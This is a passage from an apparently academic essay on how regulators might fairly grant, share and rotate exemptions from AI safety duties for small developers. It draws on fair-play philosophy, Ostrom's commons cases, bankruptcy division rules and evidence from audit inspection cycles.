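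A developer becomes a free rider if it exempts itself. It might have two honest estimates of its training compute, 9 × 10^24 and 11 × 10^24 FLOP, and report only the one below the European threshold. Or it might skip a duty because it thinks the duty is useless. Tosi discusses Michael Huemer's example of a sinking lifeboat, where an elected planner tells the passengers to bail out water and pray to Poseidon. Huemer thinks fairness requires only the bailing. Tosi answers that people who disagree about what works often can't cooperate unless each follows some rules that seem pointless. By that reasoning, a developer that considers a duty useless should ask for an exemption rather than exempt itself.

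When the law grants the exemption, any complaint has to be about the law. Tosi compares this to basketball, where players can play fair even if one school is richer than the other, but not if one team has to shoot at a smaller rim. He adds that a scheme's rules create no obligations of fair play if they are unfair enough. Lawmakers who grant unjustified exemptions therefore weaken their moral claim on the developers who have to comply, although those developers would still have a duty not to endanger people.

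### Four tests of a fair exemption

These arguments suggest four tests:

- There is a relevant difference between exempt developers and bound ones.
- Developers in the same position get the same treatment.
- The exemption doesn't shift a burden onto others without good reason.
- Exempt developers contribute in another form where they can.

The tests of difference and equal treatment come from Cullity's idea that a free rider gives herself unjustified special treatment. The tests about burdens and contributions come from Hart's idea of a shared restriction. If some people bear less of the restriction, the rest shouldn't have to bear more without a reason, and those who benefit still owe something.

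The political theorist Brian Barry doubted that one could often find a relevant difference. He argued that the state should lift a law for everyone if it is too restrictive, and generally enforce it on everyone if it is well justified. Richard Pierce's argument against special treatment for small firms has the same structure. Patten (2016), in *Religious Exemptions and Fairness*, replies that a law can be justified for most people but not for a few. For example, Minnesota required slow vehicles to display a red and orange reflective triangle. Most drivers would hardly mind, but some Amish objected to it as a "worldly display". If the triangle adds only a little safety, the state may have good reason to require it of other drivers and excuse the Amish.

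This argument helps small developers less than it helps religious believers, because it relies on the believer's burden being far more serious than ordinary inconvenience, and a startup's burden is usually money. Patten also denies that a burden alone is enough to justify an exemption. People who have fair access to resources are responsible for choosing projects that fit their means, and a startup that builds a model it can't afford to secure has made such a choice. A developer whose model could do little harm has a stronger claim to an exemption than one that faces high costs, because the duties would achieve little in its case.

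Equal treatment means applying the reason for an exemption consistently. If the reason is low risk, the exemption should cover every low-risk model, including one from a company with $50 billion in revenue. A laboratory with no revenue but $2 billion a year to spend shouldn't qualify if the reason is that small developers can't afford to comply, yet American revenue tests favour such a laboratory.

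Finley illustrates a shifted burden with four friends who maintain a trench that brings them water. When one stops dredging it, the others have to do his share, so each goes from a quarter of the work to a third. AI safety duties mostly don't work like this, since an incumbent's audit costs the same whether or not a startup has one.

The burden does shift if a regulator tightens the rules for large developers to make up for exempt ones. In the earlier example, five large developers halved their risk, and forty exempt developers brought the total yearly chance of a catastrophe to 3.20%. To reach 3% while keeping the exemptions, the regulator would have to make the large developers cut their risk by 58% instead of 50%. Those developers could reasonably ask the regulator to justify the extra eight percentage points.

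Conscientious objection is the best-known precedent for contributing in another form. Patten notes that many objectors are willing to do dangerous and unpleasant public work as long as they don't have to kill. He discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt to let every conscript choose between combat and a longer period of other public service. An exempt startup could similarly give the regulator access to its model, share records of failures, or lend engineers to help build safety tests that other small firms could use.

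Philosophers disagree about who should choose the substitute. Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown argue that people may repay a benefit in their own way. Both discuss a runner who bakes cakes for his neighbours every week instead of helping them clean the walkways. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, accepts the cakes if the neighbours are content. He is less sure about a parent who writes the other parents a poem instead of taking a turn driving the school carpool. Because people overrate their own efforts and judge in their own favour, he wants democratic procedures to settle what each person contributes to goods that everyone needs, such as national defence. Tosi likewise compares choosing your own repayment to signing a contract and then delivering something else of equal value.

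Klosko's view suits AI safety better. A startup with a dangerous model might publish useful research or share test data and think it has done its part, while the model remains as easy to steal as before. Lawmakers should decide in advance which substitutes count, and accept only those that reduce the danger the original duty addressed.

### Three groups with different complaints

**Larger rivals** object that they pay for safeguards while smaller competitors don't. This complaint is weak coming from the $20 billion incumbent. Compliance cost it 0.015% of its revenue in the earlier example, and its models are usually more dangerous than those of smaller competitors. Simmons finds it fair that those who benefit most from a scheme carry the largest share of its burdens, and the incumbent probably gains more than anyone from public confidence in AI.

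A regulated company's complaint about an exempt competitor is much stronger if the competitor has an equally dangerous model or plenty of money, because the difference that would justify the exemption is then missing. The complaint is also stronger if the regulated company is itself fairly small. A company with $60 million in revenue that spends $3 million on compliance, or 5% of its revenue, may lose customers to a company with $40 million in revenue that spends nothing. The regulator could answer that complaint by making compliance cheaper for the larger company, without ending the smaller one's exemption.

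**Developers that narrowly miss the exemption** complain about unequal treatment. Suppose two European startups each have twenty employees and the same revenue, but one trained its model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 1.01 × 10^25. The 2% difference is almost no evidence that one model is more dangerous, but by default only the second startup has systemic-risk duties.

Patten suspects that nobody can write an exemption that covers everyone who deserves it and no one else. He doesn't think this is a reason to refuse exemptions, since that would almost guarantee that some people have to obey a law that isn't justified for them. So the second startup can't object merely because a line exists, but it can object to how much changes at the line. If crossing it costs $20,000 a year, the unfairness is small, but if it costs $3 million, the startup has a serious grievance. It can also ask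 for its case to be considered individually, which the AI Act allows through waivers.

Whether an exemption is fair also depends on why the line is where it is. California set its line at $500 million in revenue as a concession to the bill's opponents, which doesn't explain why a company with $510 million should have more duties than one with $490 million. Klosko would say that when people disagree about what is fair, each should accept the result of a fair democratic procedure. This gives the larger company a reason to comply, but it can still argue for a better line.

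Members of the public who bear the risk and gain nothing from the relief have the most serious complaint. They object to being put in danger so that a company can save money. This has little to do with free riding, because the people exposed to the protein company's model would have the same objection even if every rival agreed to excuse it. A startup that would lose money by complying may owe its rivals nothing, but that doesn't entitle it to endanger strangers.

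The cost and harm rule can hide this complaint because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Exempting the translation company saves $1.8 million a year and leaves outsiders with $50,000 in expected harm. A regulator can defend that choice to the public because the risk is very small and the $300,000 saved on supervision can go towards reducing greater dangers to the same people.

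If compliance cost the protein company $3 million a year instead of $1.5 million, the total with supervision would be $3.3 million. That is $800,000 more than the harm prevented, so the rule would support an exemption. The exemption would be efficient but unfair, because the company would keep the savings while outsiders bore $2.5 million a year in expected harm, and the company could pay for hardly any of the damage from a disaster.

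In Cullity's lake example, if the clean-up made the water unsafe for the fisherman's family to drink, the other fishermen would have to give the family a morally good reason for it or compensate them. This suggests that lawmakers who exempt a risky developer similarly owe the public a morally good reason or compensation.

Fairness doesn't require eliminating all risk. Patten points out that pedestrians have a reasonable claim to safety and motorists to mobility, so the fair solution restricts both and leaves some danger. But most pedestrians also benefit from roads, while someone harmed by a model stolen from a startup may have gained nothing from the startup's exemption. The less people gain from an exemption, the less risk it can fairly impose on them.

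### When the claims are equal

An exemption can pass all four tests and still leave a hard choice. Suppose the forty small developers in the earlier example have the same revenue, the same $1.5 million compliance cost and the same 0.05% yearly risk. All forty have a good claim to an exemption, but the 2% limit on total risk left room for only fifteen, so twenty-five must be refused.

Excusing all forty developers or none would treat them equally. But excusing all of them would break the limit, and excusing none would cost fifteen developers a total of $22.5 million a year, even though each of their exemptions passes the cost and harm rule and all fifteen fit within the limit. The developers also can't decide for themselves who is exempt. Klosko considers a country that needs only half of its eligible adults in the armed forces. The country can excuse the other half, but nobody may excuse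 herself on the grounds that enough others will serve. He calls for a fair mechanism, such as a draft lottery.

Nozick describes an even closer case, in which many people each do something slightly risky and together endanger everyone. He denies that any person or group is entitled to pick who may continue, but suggests that the risk-takers might agree on a random procedure to hand out a limited number of permissions. He also saw that such an agreement could fail, because each person would do better to stay out of it and carry on while the others held back. A regulator can compel all forty developers to take part, but it still needs a way to choose among them.

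Need seems a natural basis for choosing which developers to exempt, and it works when the differences are large. A startup that would go bankrupt if it had to comply has a stronger claim than one that would have to delay a product. But need can't decide between developers whose needs are equal, and looking for tiny differences doesn't help. Suppose compliance would take 15.1% of one developer's revenue and 15.0% of another's. The gap is probably smaller than the error in either estimate. Even a real gap of that size could justify only slightly more help for the first developer, not a full exemption for one and nothing for the other. If the gap persisted, the same developer would also get the exemption every year.

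Ranking developers by need would also create bad incentives. The developers would supply most of the figures, and given the biases Klosko describes, even honest ones would tend to overstate their hardship. A wasteful firm could rank above a frugal one. Some developers would rank high because their models are dangerous and therefore expensive to secure, which is a reason to help them pay rather than exempt them.

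The regulator can still use need to decide which developers are eligible. To choose among those with equal claims, it needs a method that doesn't treat any of them as more deserving, such as drawing lots or taking turns.

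## How can a limited number of exemptions be shared?

The regimes compared earlier exempt everyone who passes a test, however many qualify, and none allots exemptions by turn or by lot. A regulator that capped the total risk from exempt developers would have to choose which ones to exempt. The best evidence on how people make such choices comes from fisheries and irrigation. In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied users of shared resources who made their own rules and kept to them, in some cases for hundreds of years. Farmers near Valencia, for example, have taken turns for centuries at a river too small for all of them to use at once.

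### How far a risk budget resembles a river

Exempt developers share a risk budget as farmers share a water supply, and what one uses is no longer available to the others. The budget in the earlier example had room for fifteen ordinary exempt developers, and the protein company alone would take up ten of those places. Each developer keeps what it saves on compliance, while all of them share the loss of room, so none has much reason to limit how much of the budget it uses.

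But users of a river can see how much water is left. In Alicante, another of the Spanish districts that Ostrom describes, irrigators could read the reservoir's level on a board outside a tavern. No one can measure how much of a risk budget is left, so a regime that has exceeded its budget looks the same as one that hasn't until something goes wrong.

Developers also have less reason to limit total risk than fishers have to limit the total catch. Overfishing ruins the fishers' own living, whereas a startup that takes on too much risk mostly endangers strangers. So although developers might help to divide a risk budget fairly, a public authority has to set its size.

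The users Ostrom studied also didn't differ greatly in wealth or skill. They farmed the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to inherit them, whereas a startup may close or be sold before its turn for an exemption comes.

### Turns at sea and on the canals

In the early 1970s, the roughly 100 fishers of Alanya, a port on Turkey's southern coast, were fighting over the best places to set their nets, sometimes violently, and the competition raised their costs. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than ten years adjusting a system of turns. Every September, the fishers listed every licensed fisher in town, including those outside the cooperative, and all the usable sites, which they spaced far enough apart that one net didn't block fish from the next. They drew lots for starting positions. Until January, each boat moved one site east every day. After that,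 the fish swam the other way, and the boats moved west.

There were sometimes more boats than fishing sites. In 1983, the town had 37 boats and 34 sites, according to SES Library's case file *Alanya Coastal Fishery*. Crews that drew blanks rested, mended nets or fished with longlines until the rotation gave them a site. On those numbers, a boat went without a site about one day in twelve. The lottery decided only where each boat started, and the daily moves then gave every boat its share of good and bad sites. Kaivanto (2018) models such lotteries with game theory and finds that they are procedurally fair and raise the fishery's total expected value.

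Exemption slots would be much scarcer than fishing sites. With forty developers and fifteen slots, most developers would get no exemption in any given year, and giving each developer three exempt years would take eight years.

Around Valencia, irrigation rules change with the state of the river. In the rare years when water is abundant, farmers take as much as they need. When the river is at its ordinary low level, they take turns along each canal, from its head to its tail. On his turn, a farmer may take all the water his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready to open his gate, he has to wait for the next round. In severe drought, the crops that most need water get it first.

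In nearby Murcia, each farmer gets water for a fixed length of time. He knows when he can open his gate but not how much water he will get, whereas a Valencian farmer knows he will get enough but not exactly when. Exemptions would have to work more like Murcia's system, because a Valencian farmer who takes a lot of water only delays his neighbours, but a developer that took as much risk as it liked during its turn would exceed the risk budget. Each exemption would need a limit on risk as well as a fixed period.

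Valencia's rule about missed turns would work well for exemptions too, because if developers could save unused exempt years, several might use them at once and together exceed the limit.

### Which of Ostrom's conditions apply

Ostrom lists eight features shared by the long-lasting institutions she studied. She calls the list "quite speculative" and doesn't claim that every feature is necessary. Four of the features are directly relevant to exemptions.

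Clear membership matters because people won't hold back if outsiders can take what they leave. Alanya settled who was a member with its September list. An AI regulator would need a register of eligible developers, which it lacks today. Registering would therefore be the one new duty for every small developer if a limited number of exemptions were shared.

Monitoring took little effort in these places because the rules put people who might cheat near those they would harm. The farmer next in line waited by the canal, where he could see if his neighbour kept the gate open too long. An Alanya fisher who sneaked into a good spot would meet the crew whose turn it was. Fifteenth-century records of fines survive for Castellón, an irrigation district organised much like Valencia's. Ostrom estimates from them that farmers had about 25,000 chances a year to steal water, compared with about 200 recorded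 thefts. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers stole on only about 3% of those occasions.

A rotation of exemptions would also give waiting developers a motive to watch whoever is exempt, but they could see much less than farmers who share a canal. They would notice if a rival didn't publish a transparency report after its turn ended, but they couldn't tell whether it had gone back to guarding its model's weights. Even in Castellón, where everyone could see the canals, paid guards brought roughly two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. An AI regulator would need inspectors to check anything that happens inside a company.

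Graduated penalties start low and rise with the seriousness of the offence. Castellón's guards usually charged a few pennies, and two-thirds of the people they fined in a year were fined only once. Ostrom thinks that heavily punishing someone who normally obeys but breaks a rule in a desperate moment causes resentment that a small fine avoids. SES Library reports that in Alanya, a fisher who broke the rotation could face social pressure or exclusion from future lotteries. A developer that overstayed its exemption could likewise lose its next turn. Losing a turn would suit a late report but would be too mild for a developer that left a dangerous model unprotected, because nobody can recover stolen weights, whereas a farmer can make up for stolen water in the next round.

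Most of the users in Ostrom's cases had a say in the rules, which helped because they knew the local conditions. She doubts that officials could have mapped Alanya's fishing sites without a full-time crew on the water. Small developers also know better than a regulator which duties burden them most. But a vote among users can leave people out. Alicante's general assembly was open only to farmers with at least 1.8 hectares, although 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. For AI, the people who most need a voice are those exposed to the risk, who hold no exemption and would not join an association of developers.

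Irrigation societies in the northern Philippines, called *zanjeras*, pay their officers with plots at the tail of the canal, where water runs short first. This gives the officers a reason to care about the farmers who are worst placed. An AI regulator can't copy that directly, but it could let representatives of the people exposed to the risks vote on whether to grant the next round of exemptions.

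### Dividing ten units of risk

Some exemptions can be divided. Suppose the risk budget is ten units, where one unit is a 0.01% yearly chance of a catastrophe. Four developers ask to leave 2, 4, 6 and 8 units of risk uncovered, or 20 in total. A developer that receives only part of its request must perform enough safety duties to reduce its uncovered risk to its share.

Economists call this a claims problem, and they use the same mathematics to divide a bankrupt company's assets among its creditors. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, surveys the rules that people have proposed for it, some of them very old. Three rules give these results:

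| Rule | Claim of 2 | Claim of 4 | Claim of 6 | Claim of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Constrained equal awards | 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 5.33 |

The proportional rule, which goes back to Aristotle, gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. There are ten units for claims totaling 20, so each developer gets half of its claim.

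Constrained equal awards, which Thomson traces to the medieval philosopher Maimonides, gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. This favours developers with small claims. Equal shares would be 2.5 units each, but the smallest claimant asked for only 2, so the rule gives it 2 and divides the other 8 equally among the rest.

Constrained equal losses, also from Maimonides, divides the shortfall equally, except that no developer can lose more than it claimed. The developers must give up ten units between them, which would be 2.5 each, but the smallest claimant claimed only 2. It therefore gets nothing, and the others lose 2.67 each. This rule favours the largest claimant, which gets more than half the budget.

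The two equalising rules still give very different results as the budget shrinks. With only four units to share, constrained equal awards would give each developer one unit, while constrained equal losses would give three to the largest developer, one to the second largest and none to the two smallest.

### Is a larger request a stronger claim?

Ertemel, Kumar and Mukherjee (2026) describe the proportional rule and constrained equal awards as competing ideals of fairness. The philosopher John Broome favors proportional shares, but in proportion to the strength of each claim, which may have little to do with its size.

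Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, distinguish the strength of a claim from its amount. Suppose Romeo owes $20 to Abram and $60 to Benvolio but has only $40. He made a promise to each of them, so their claims are equally strong though different in amount, and the fair division is $10 and $30. Suppose instead that Anna has worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta three days, and the project earns $20. Each has a claim to part of the same $20, but Beta's claim is three times as strong.

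In Wintein and Heilmann's terms, Abram's claim is absolute because Romeo owes him the full $20, whatever he owes anyone else. Anna's claim is notional because she is due a share of the money whose size depends on how her claim compares with Beta's.

A developer's claim to leave risk uncovered looks much more like Anna's. The largest claimant was never promised eight units and didn't earn them by building a more dangerous model. If the four developers have equally strong claims to a share of the ten units, each should get 2.5. The smallest can use only 2, so the result is constrained equal awards. The proportional rule would be fairer if a larger request reflected a stronger reason, such as a public service that the developer couldn't provide more safely.

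The argument for constrained equal losses is that, if every unit of risk costs the same to remove, it comes closest to giving the developers equal compliance bills. But it does so by letting the most dangerous developer leave the most risk in place. People exposed to that risk are unlikely to accept equal bills as a good enough reason.

The rules also differ in how much a developer can gain by exaggerating its claim. If the largest claimant asks for 10 units instead of 8, it gains nothing under constrained equal awards, about 0.55 units under the proportional rule and 1.33 under constrained equal losses. This is a strong argument for constrained equal awards, since developers would supply most of the figures behind their own claims.

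Equal awards has a different weakness, because a company can gain by splitting. If the largest claimant became two companies with claims of 4 each, all five claimants would get 2 units, and the pair would hold 4 instead of 2.67. Under constrained equal losses, companies can gain by merging. The two smallest developers get 1.33 units between them if they apply separately but 2.67 if they apply as one company with a claim of 6. In *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules*, Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar (2026) use such manoeuvres to distinguish the two rules, and prove that constrained equal awards is the only rule that combines a strong resistance to merging with one further technical condition. Under the proportional rule, companies gain nothing by splitting or merging.

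Splitting is easier to stop than exaggeration, because a regulator can count affiliated companies as one claimant, as FRONTIER does in its financial tests, but can rarely prove that a developer overstated its risk. The equal awards rule also keeps the largest single share at 2.67 units, compared with 4 under the proportional rule and 5.33 under equal losses, which matters when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

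None of this requires the regulator to hand out all ten units. Broome thinks fairness is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that equal treatment of equal claims is perfectly fair even if the claimants get "none at all". Other philosophers think this is not enough. Brad Hooker, whom Wintein and Heilmann quote, wants claims satisfied as fully as possible. Wintein and Heilmann also give that aim priority over proportion when the two conflict.

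Hooker is surely right about creditors, since a debtor who kept the money would wrong them all equally. But a risk budget limits how much danger the public has to accept, and nobody owes the whole of it to developers. A regulator that leaves some of it unused isn't withholding a debt, though it may waste money on duties that cost more than the harm they prevent.

### Exemptions that can't be divided

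Some exemptions, such as one from a yearly audit, can't be split between developers because half an audit wouldn't be useful. The regulator therefore has to decide which developers get them.

**Priority by need** serves claimants in order of hardship, worst first, until nothing is left. Those late in the order may get nothing. In the ten-unit example, serving the largest claim first gives 8 units to that developer, 2 to the next and none to the rest. Valencia allocates water by need only in severe drought. Farmers are supposed to limit their own use at first, and as the drought goes on, an elected official called the syndic increasingly decides how long each may irrigate. The syndic can inspect the crops, but a regulator has to judge hardship from accounts that the developers prepared, which invites the exaggeration described earlier.

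**A lottery** can give each developer a chance at an exemption that can't be divided. Broome holds that people with equal claims to an indivisible good should have equal chances of getting it, and that someone with a stronger claim should have a better chance. Sharadin defends such weighted lotteries. If six developers compete for one exemption and one has a claim twice as strong as each of the others', that developer should have a two in seven chance of winning, and each of the others one in seven.

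James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that we can rarely quantify the strength of claims. Sharadin replies that their objection does not affect Broome's account of what fairness requires. That may be so, but a regulator still has to run the lottery. Each developer would argue for a higher weight, so it would be safer to give every eligible developer an equal chance.

A lottery can also decide the order in which developers receive divisible units. Thomson describes a "random arrival" rule, which averages the results over every possible order. In the ten-unit example, the averages are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same as the proportional shares. But with a single draw, a developer could receive far more or less than its average. The largest claimant would get all 8 of its units in a third of the possible orders and nothing in another third.

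The obvious way to cheat in a lottery is to enter twice. With six entrants and two exemptions, each entrant has a 33% chance of winning. If one of them secretly enters a second company, its chance of winning at least one exemption rises to 52%.

**An auction** gives slots to whoever will pay most. Alicante's irrigators have long bought and sold water this way. Each holder of a water right receives paper scrip for a period of water use, which can be as short as 20 seconds. Farmers trade scrip among themselves and buy more at a Sunday auction, where the irrigation community also sells some hours to cover its running costs. Before bidding, farmers can see who bought water in the last round and at what price. Ostrom reports a comparison by Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson, which found that, leaving aside the cost of water and administration, Alicante's farmers used their other resources most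 efficiently and Valencia's least efficiently.

Selling exemptions could also save money. Suppose two of six developers would each spend $3 million a year to comply and the other four would each spend $1 million. An auction of two exemptions would probably go to the two developers with the higher costs, saving $6 million a year. Taking turns would save an average of $3.3 million a year. The proceeds of the auction could also go to the people who bear the risk, which would answer their complaint better than a free exemption.

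If exemptions were auctioned, a developer's bid would depend on how much an exemption would save it and how much it could afford, neither of which strengthens its claim to one. A laboratory with $2 billion to spend could outbid every startup. A large company might buy exemptions and leave them unused so that its smaller rivals have to pay for compliance. The highest bidders could also be the developers a regulator should least want to exempt, because their models are the most dangerous.

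After farmers in Alicante built a dam in 1594, holders of older water rights could sell or rent them only to owners of land in the district. A market in exemptions would similarly need to be limited to small developers, who would have to trade units of risk instead of slots. If a developer with a 0.05% yearly risk sold its slot to the protein company, the exempted risk would increase tenfold even though the number of exemptions stayed the same.

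### Six developers and two slots

**Rotation** treats it as fair to exempt each developer for an equal amount of time. Suppose six developers have equal risks, equal costs and equally strong claims, and the risk budget allows two exemptions each year. The regulator exempts A and B in the first year, C and D in the second, and E and F in the third, then starts again, so each developer is exempt one year in three.

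A yearly lottery for the same two slots would also give each developer an average of one exempt year in three. The difference shows in what actually happens to a particular developer over six years:

| Exempt years out of six | Rotation | Yearly lottery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% |
| One | 0% | 26% |
| Two | 100% | 33% |
| Three | 0% | 22% |
| Four or more | 0% | 10% |

Under the lottery, there is about a 47% chance that at least one of the six developers would get no exemption in six years. There is less than a 3% chance that each developer would be exempted exactly once in the first three years, as always happens under a rotation.

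These gaps would affect competition. If compliance costs $1.5 million a year and an exempt developer avoids all of it, a developer with four exempt years would save $6 million more than a rival with none. Both had an equal chance in each draw, so on Broome's view the loser was treated fairly. It would still have good reason to prefer the rotation, which gives developers equal results as well as equal chances.

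A rotation needs a starting order, and an earlier exemption is worth more than a later one. At a discount rate of 20% a year, a saving of $1.5 million two years from now is worth about $1.04 million today. Drawing lots is the natural way to choose the order, as in Alanya. The regulator could also reverse the order in the second round, so that A and B are exempt in years one and six, C and D in years two and five, and E and F in years three and four. This evens out the waiting, but it leaves E and F exempt for two years in a row.

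Rotation works best if the group is stable. If F closes in the second year, it never gets its turn, while A has already had one. A yearly lottery works better when developers come and go, because each has the same chance every year for as long as it exists. A lottery can also easily include new developers. In a rotation, they should join at the back. Otherwise, a company could take its turn, shut down and reappear at the front under a new name.

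The main way to abuse a rotation is to postpone a dangerous project until an exempt year. Developers can do this because they know their exempt years in advance, which also helps honest firms plan their spending. A lottery held shortly before each year begins leaves less time for such abuse to be planned. With either method, the regulator should recheck a developer's risk just before its exemption starts, because the risk budget had room for two developers at the risk they posed when they joined.

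## Which safety duties can be excused in turn?

Rotating exemptions gives developers in the same position equal relief, but this is only worthwhile if a duty can safely stop for a year. The gap must not cause harm that lasts beyond that year, and stopping must save the developer money.

An exempt year suits only duties that fall due on a fixed schedule, such as the six-monthly risk reports in Anthropic's framework, which are due whatever the developer has been doing. It does not suit security, which must be maintained every day. Nor does it suit system cards, which are transparency reports on individual models, due only when a developer releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. A developer that releases nothing in its exempt year gains nothing from being excused from release-time duties, while one that releases its most dangerous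 model that year escapes those duties when they matter most.

| Duty | Lasting harm from a one-year gap | Money saved by stopping | Suitable for turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Little, if the developer keeps its records | Most of the fee | Yes |
| External testing | Serious for a new model, slight for an unchanged one | The testers' fees | Only for repeat tests |
| Published safety framework | Little from a late update, serious if the precautions stop | Almost none | No |
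| Transparency report | Little, if the report is only late | A few weeks of staff time | Possible, but hardly worthwhile |
| Incident reporting | Serious, because warnings come too late | Almost none | No |
| Security of model weights | Serious, because theft is permanent | Often less than the cost of restarting | No |

An audit mostly examines work that the developer has already done, so an auditor who skips one year can examine two years' work in the next. If an audit costs $400,000 and catching up on a missed year adds $100,000, three yearly audits cost $1.2 million, while two audits with one catch-up cost $900,000, a quarter less. However, some faults go unnoticed for a year longer. The developer also has to keep its test results, transcripts and security logs throughout the exempt year so that the next auditor can examine them.

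External testing is harder to postpone because much of its value comes before release. If testers find a dangerous ability a year late, users have already had it for a year, and if the developer published the weights, nobody can recall them. Repeat tests are easier to postpone. A developer might retest an old model because testing methods have improved, but if the model has changed little and did badly at dangerous tasks last time, waiting another year adds little risk.

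Once a developer has written its framework, publishing it costs almost nothing. The expense comes from the precautions the framework prescribes, so excusing a developer from following it would mean excusing the developer from security and testing. A transparency report can be late without much harm, but skipping it saves little money.

Incident reports lose most of their value if they are late, because a report that comes a year later can't help anyone contain the damage. Anthropic's framework gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it, and the government would share the reports with other agencies and national laboratories. In a year without incidents, the duty requires little beyond monitoring, and a developer that stops monitoring also won't have the records its next auditor needs.

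Security is the duty least suited to being excused in turn, partly because thieves can learn the schedule. Suppose a thief will make one serious attempt to steal a model's weights in three years, with a 10% chance of success against a protected developer and an 80% chance against an unprotected one. If the developer is exempt for one of those years and the thief strikes at a random time, the chance of theft averages 33%. If the thief knows the schedule and waits for the exempt year, the chance is 80%, and the two years of security give no protection against that attempt. Restoring security afterwards also doesn't recover the stolen copy.

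### When a year off costs more than complying

A developer doesn't get back its setup costs when a duty is paused. Suppose a security programme costs $1 million to set up and $300,000 a year to run. If the developer stops the programme in the second year, restarting it in the third means hiring new staff and rechecking every machine, which costs another $500,000.

| Cost over three years | Comply throughout | Pause in the second year |
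|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Running costs | $0.9 million | $0.6 million |
| Restart | None | $0.5 million |
| Total | $1.9 million | $2.1 million |

The year off costs the developer $200,000 more than complying. A sensible developer would keep the programme running and ignore its exemption, so the regulator would have used a scarce slot without helping anyone.

A pause saves money only if:

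R < m × k

R is the cost of restarting, m is the yearly running cost and k is the number of exempt years in a row. With these figures, a two-year break would save $100,000 but leave the model unprotected for twice as long.

A developer does better if its first exempt year comes before it has set anything up, because it avoids $300,000 in running costs and postpones the $1 million set-up cost. This works only once, because by its next turn the developer has a programme to dismantle. Set-up is more than half of the $1.9 million total cost, so a grant towards it would help a small developer far more than a year's exemption.

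Audits avoid this problem because an outside firm does most of the work and charges by the visit, so a developer has little to dismantle when it isn't being audited.

### Moving the riskiest work into the exempt year

Developers can also schedule risky work for their exempt years. In the earlier example, two of the six developers are exempt each year. If each developer did one risky training run every three years, and the timing were unrelated to the rota, the rules would cover four of the six runs on average. If every developer scheduled its run for its exempt year, the rules would cover none of the runs, even though they apply to each developer two years in three.

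This also means exempt developers can use more of the risk budget than the regulator planned. Suppose each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe is 0.13% in the year of its risky run and 0.01% in each of the other two years, which averages 0.05%. A regulator that budgets by the average expects two exempt developers to use 0.10% a year, but if both do their risky runs while exempt, they use 0.26% that year.

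A manager who would pay $500,000 for tests in December and nothing in January has an ordinary business reason to wait, so this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Competition limits how long a company can wait. Few startups could put off their main model for two years, but a delay of a few months would often be worthwhile.

Air pollution provides good evidence that people respond to schedules like this. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors measured air quality only once every six days, on dates known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other five days. Polluters cut back on monitored days, especially when their city was at high risk of breaking the limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. The Act's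 standards still applied on unmonitored days, so an exemption that lifted the duty itself would give developers an even stronger reason to shift their work into exempt periods.

A regulator could reduce the problem by attaching duties to the model instead of the year, so that a model trained in an exempt year would still need testing before release. But that would remove much of the relief the exemption provides, and it would not address theft or accidents during training.

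### Rotating the inspections instead

In the best working model, which comes from accounting, firms always have the duty but are inspected in turn. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, the board annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and generally inspects those that audit 100 or fewer at least once every three years. Small firms must still follow the auditing standards in years without an inspection.

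The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that the board inspected 171 firms in 2024 and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. Only 14 of those firms were on the yearly cycle, so the long cycle saves inspectors a great deal of time. It saves the small firms less, because they must still do their audits properly in the years when they aren't inspected.

Hundreds of small firms registered with the PCAOB in its first two years, and inspecting them all on the same timetable would have produced a rush of work every third year. The PCAOB's *Retention of Rule 4003(d) Relating to Inspection Frequency* explains that the board adjusted the dates of the firms' first two inspections to spread the work out. An AI regulator that registered forty small developers at once would need to do the same.

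Studies suggest that the three-year cycle lowers audit quality. Tanyi and Litt (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, compared small and midsize audit firms on either side of the 100-client line, leaving out the four largest. They found no significant difference between the two groups from 2000 to 2003, before the inspections took effect. From 2004 to 2011, clients of firms inspected yearly were significantly less likely to misstate their accounts. They were also less likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that a company has adjusted its figures to reach the forecast. When a firm moved from the three-year cycle to the yearly one, its clients' reporting improved.

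Part of the difference may come from the clients. Tanyi and Litt found that firms on the yearly cycle became more likely to drop risky clients and take on safe ones, though the main results held when they matched similar firms. The extra quality also came with significantly higher fees for these firms' clients.

The PCAOB's own figures are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Among firms outside the big global networks, inspectors in 2024 found serious deficiencies in about 52% of the audits they reviewed at firms inspected every year, and in about 61% at firms on the three-year cycle. The two groups differ in other ways too, and inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the nine-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the inspection schedule.

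Abbott and Buslepp (2021), in *The impact of the PCAOB triennial inspection process*, found that auditors on the three-year cycle put in more effort in inspection years and less in the years between, even though inspectors may examine any audit from the three years. Their clients reported significantly lower accruals in inspection years. (Accruals are income and costs that a company records before the cash moves, and they can be used to make its accounts look better.) There was also some evidence that auditors learned to vary their effort this way after the first round of inspections.

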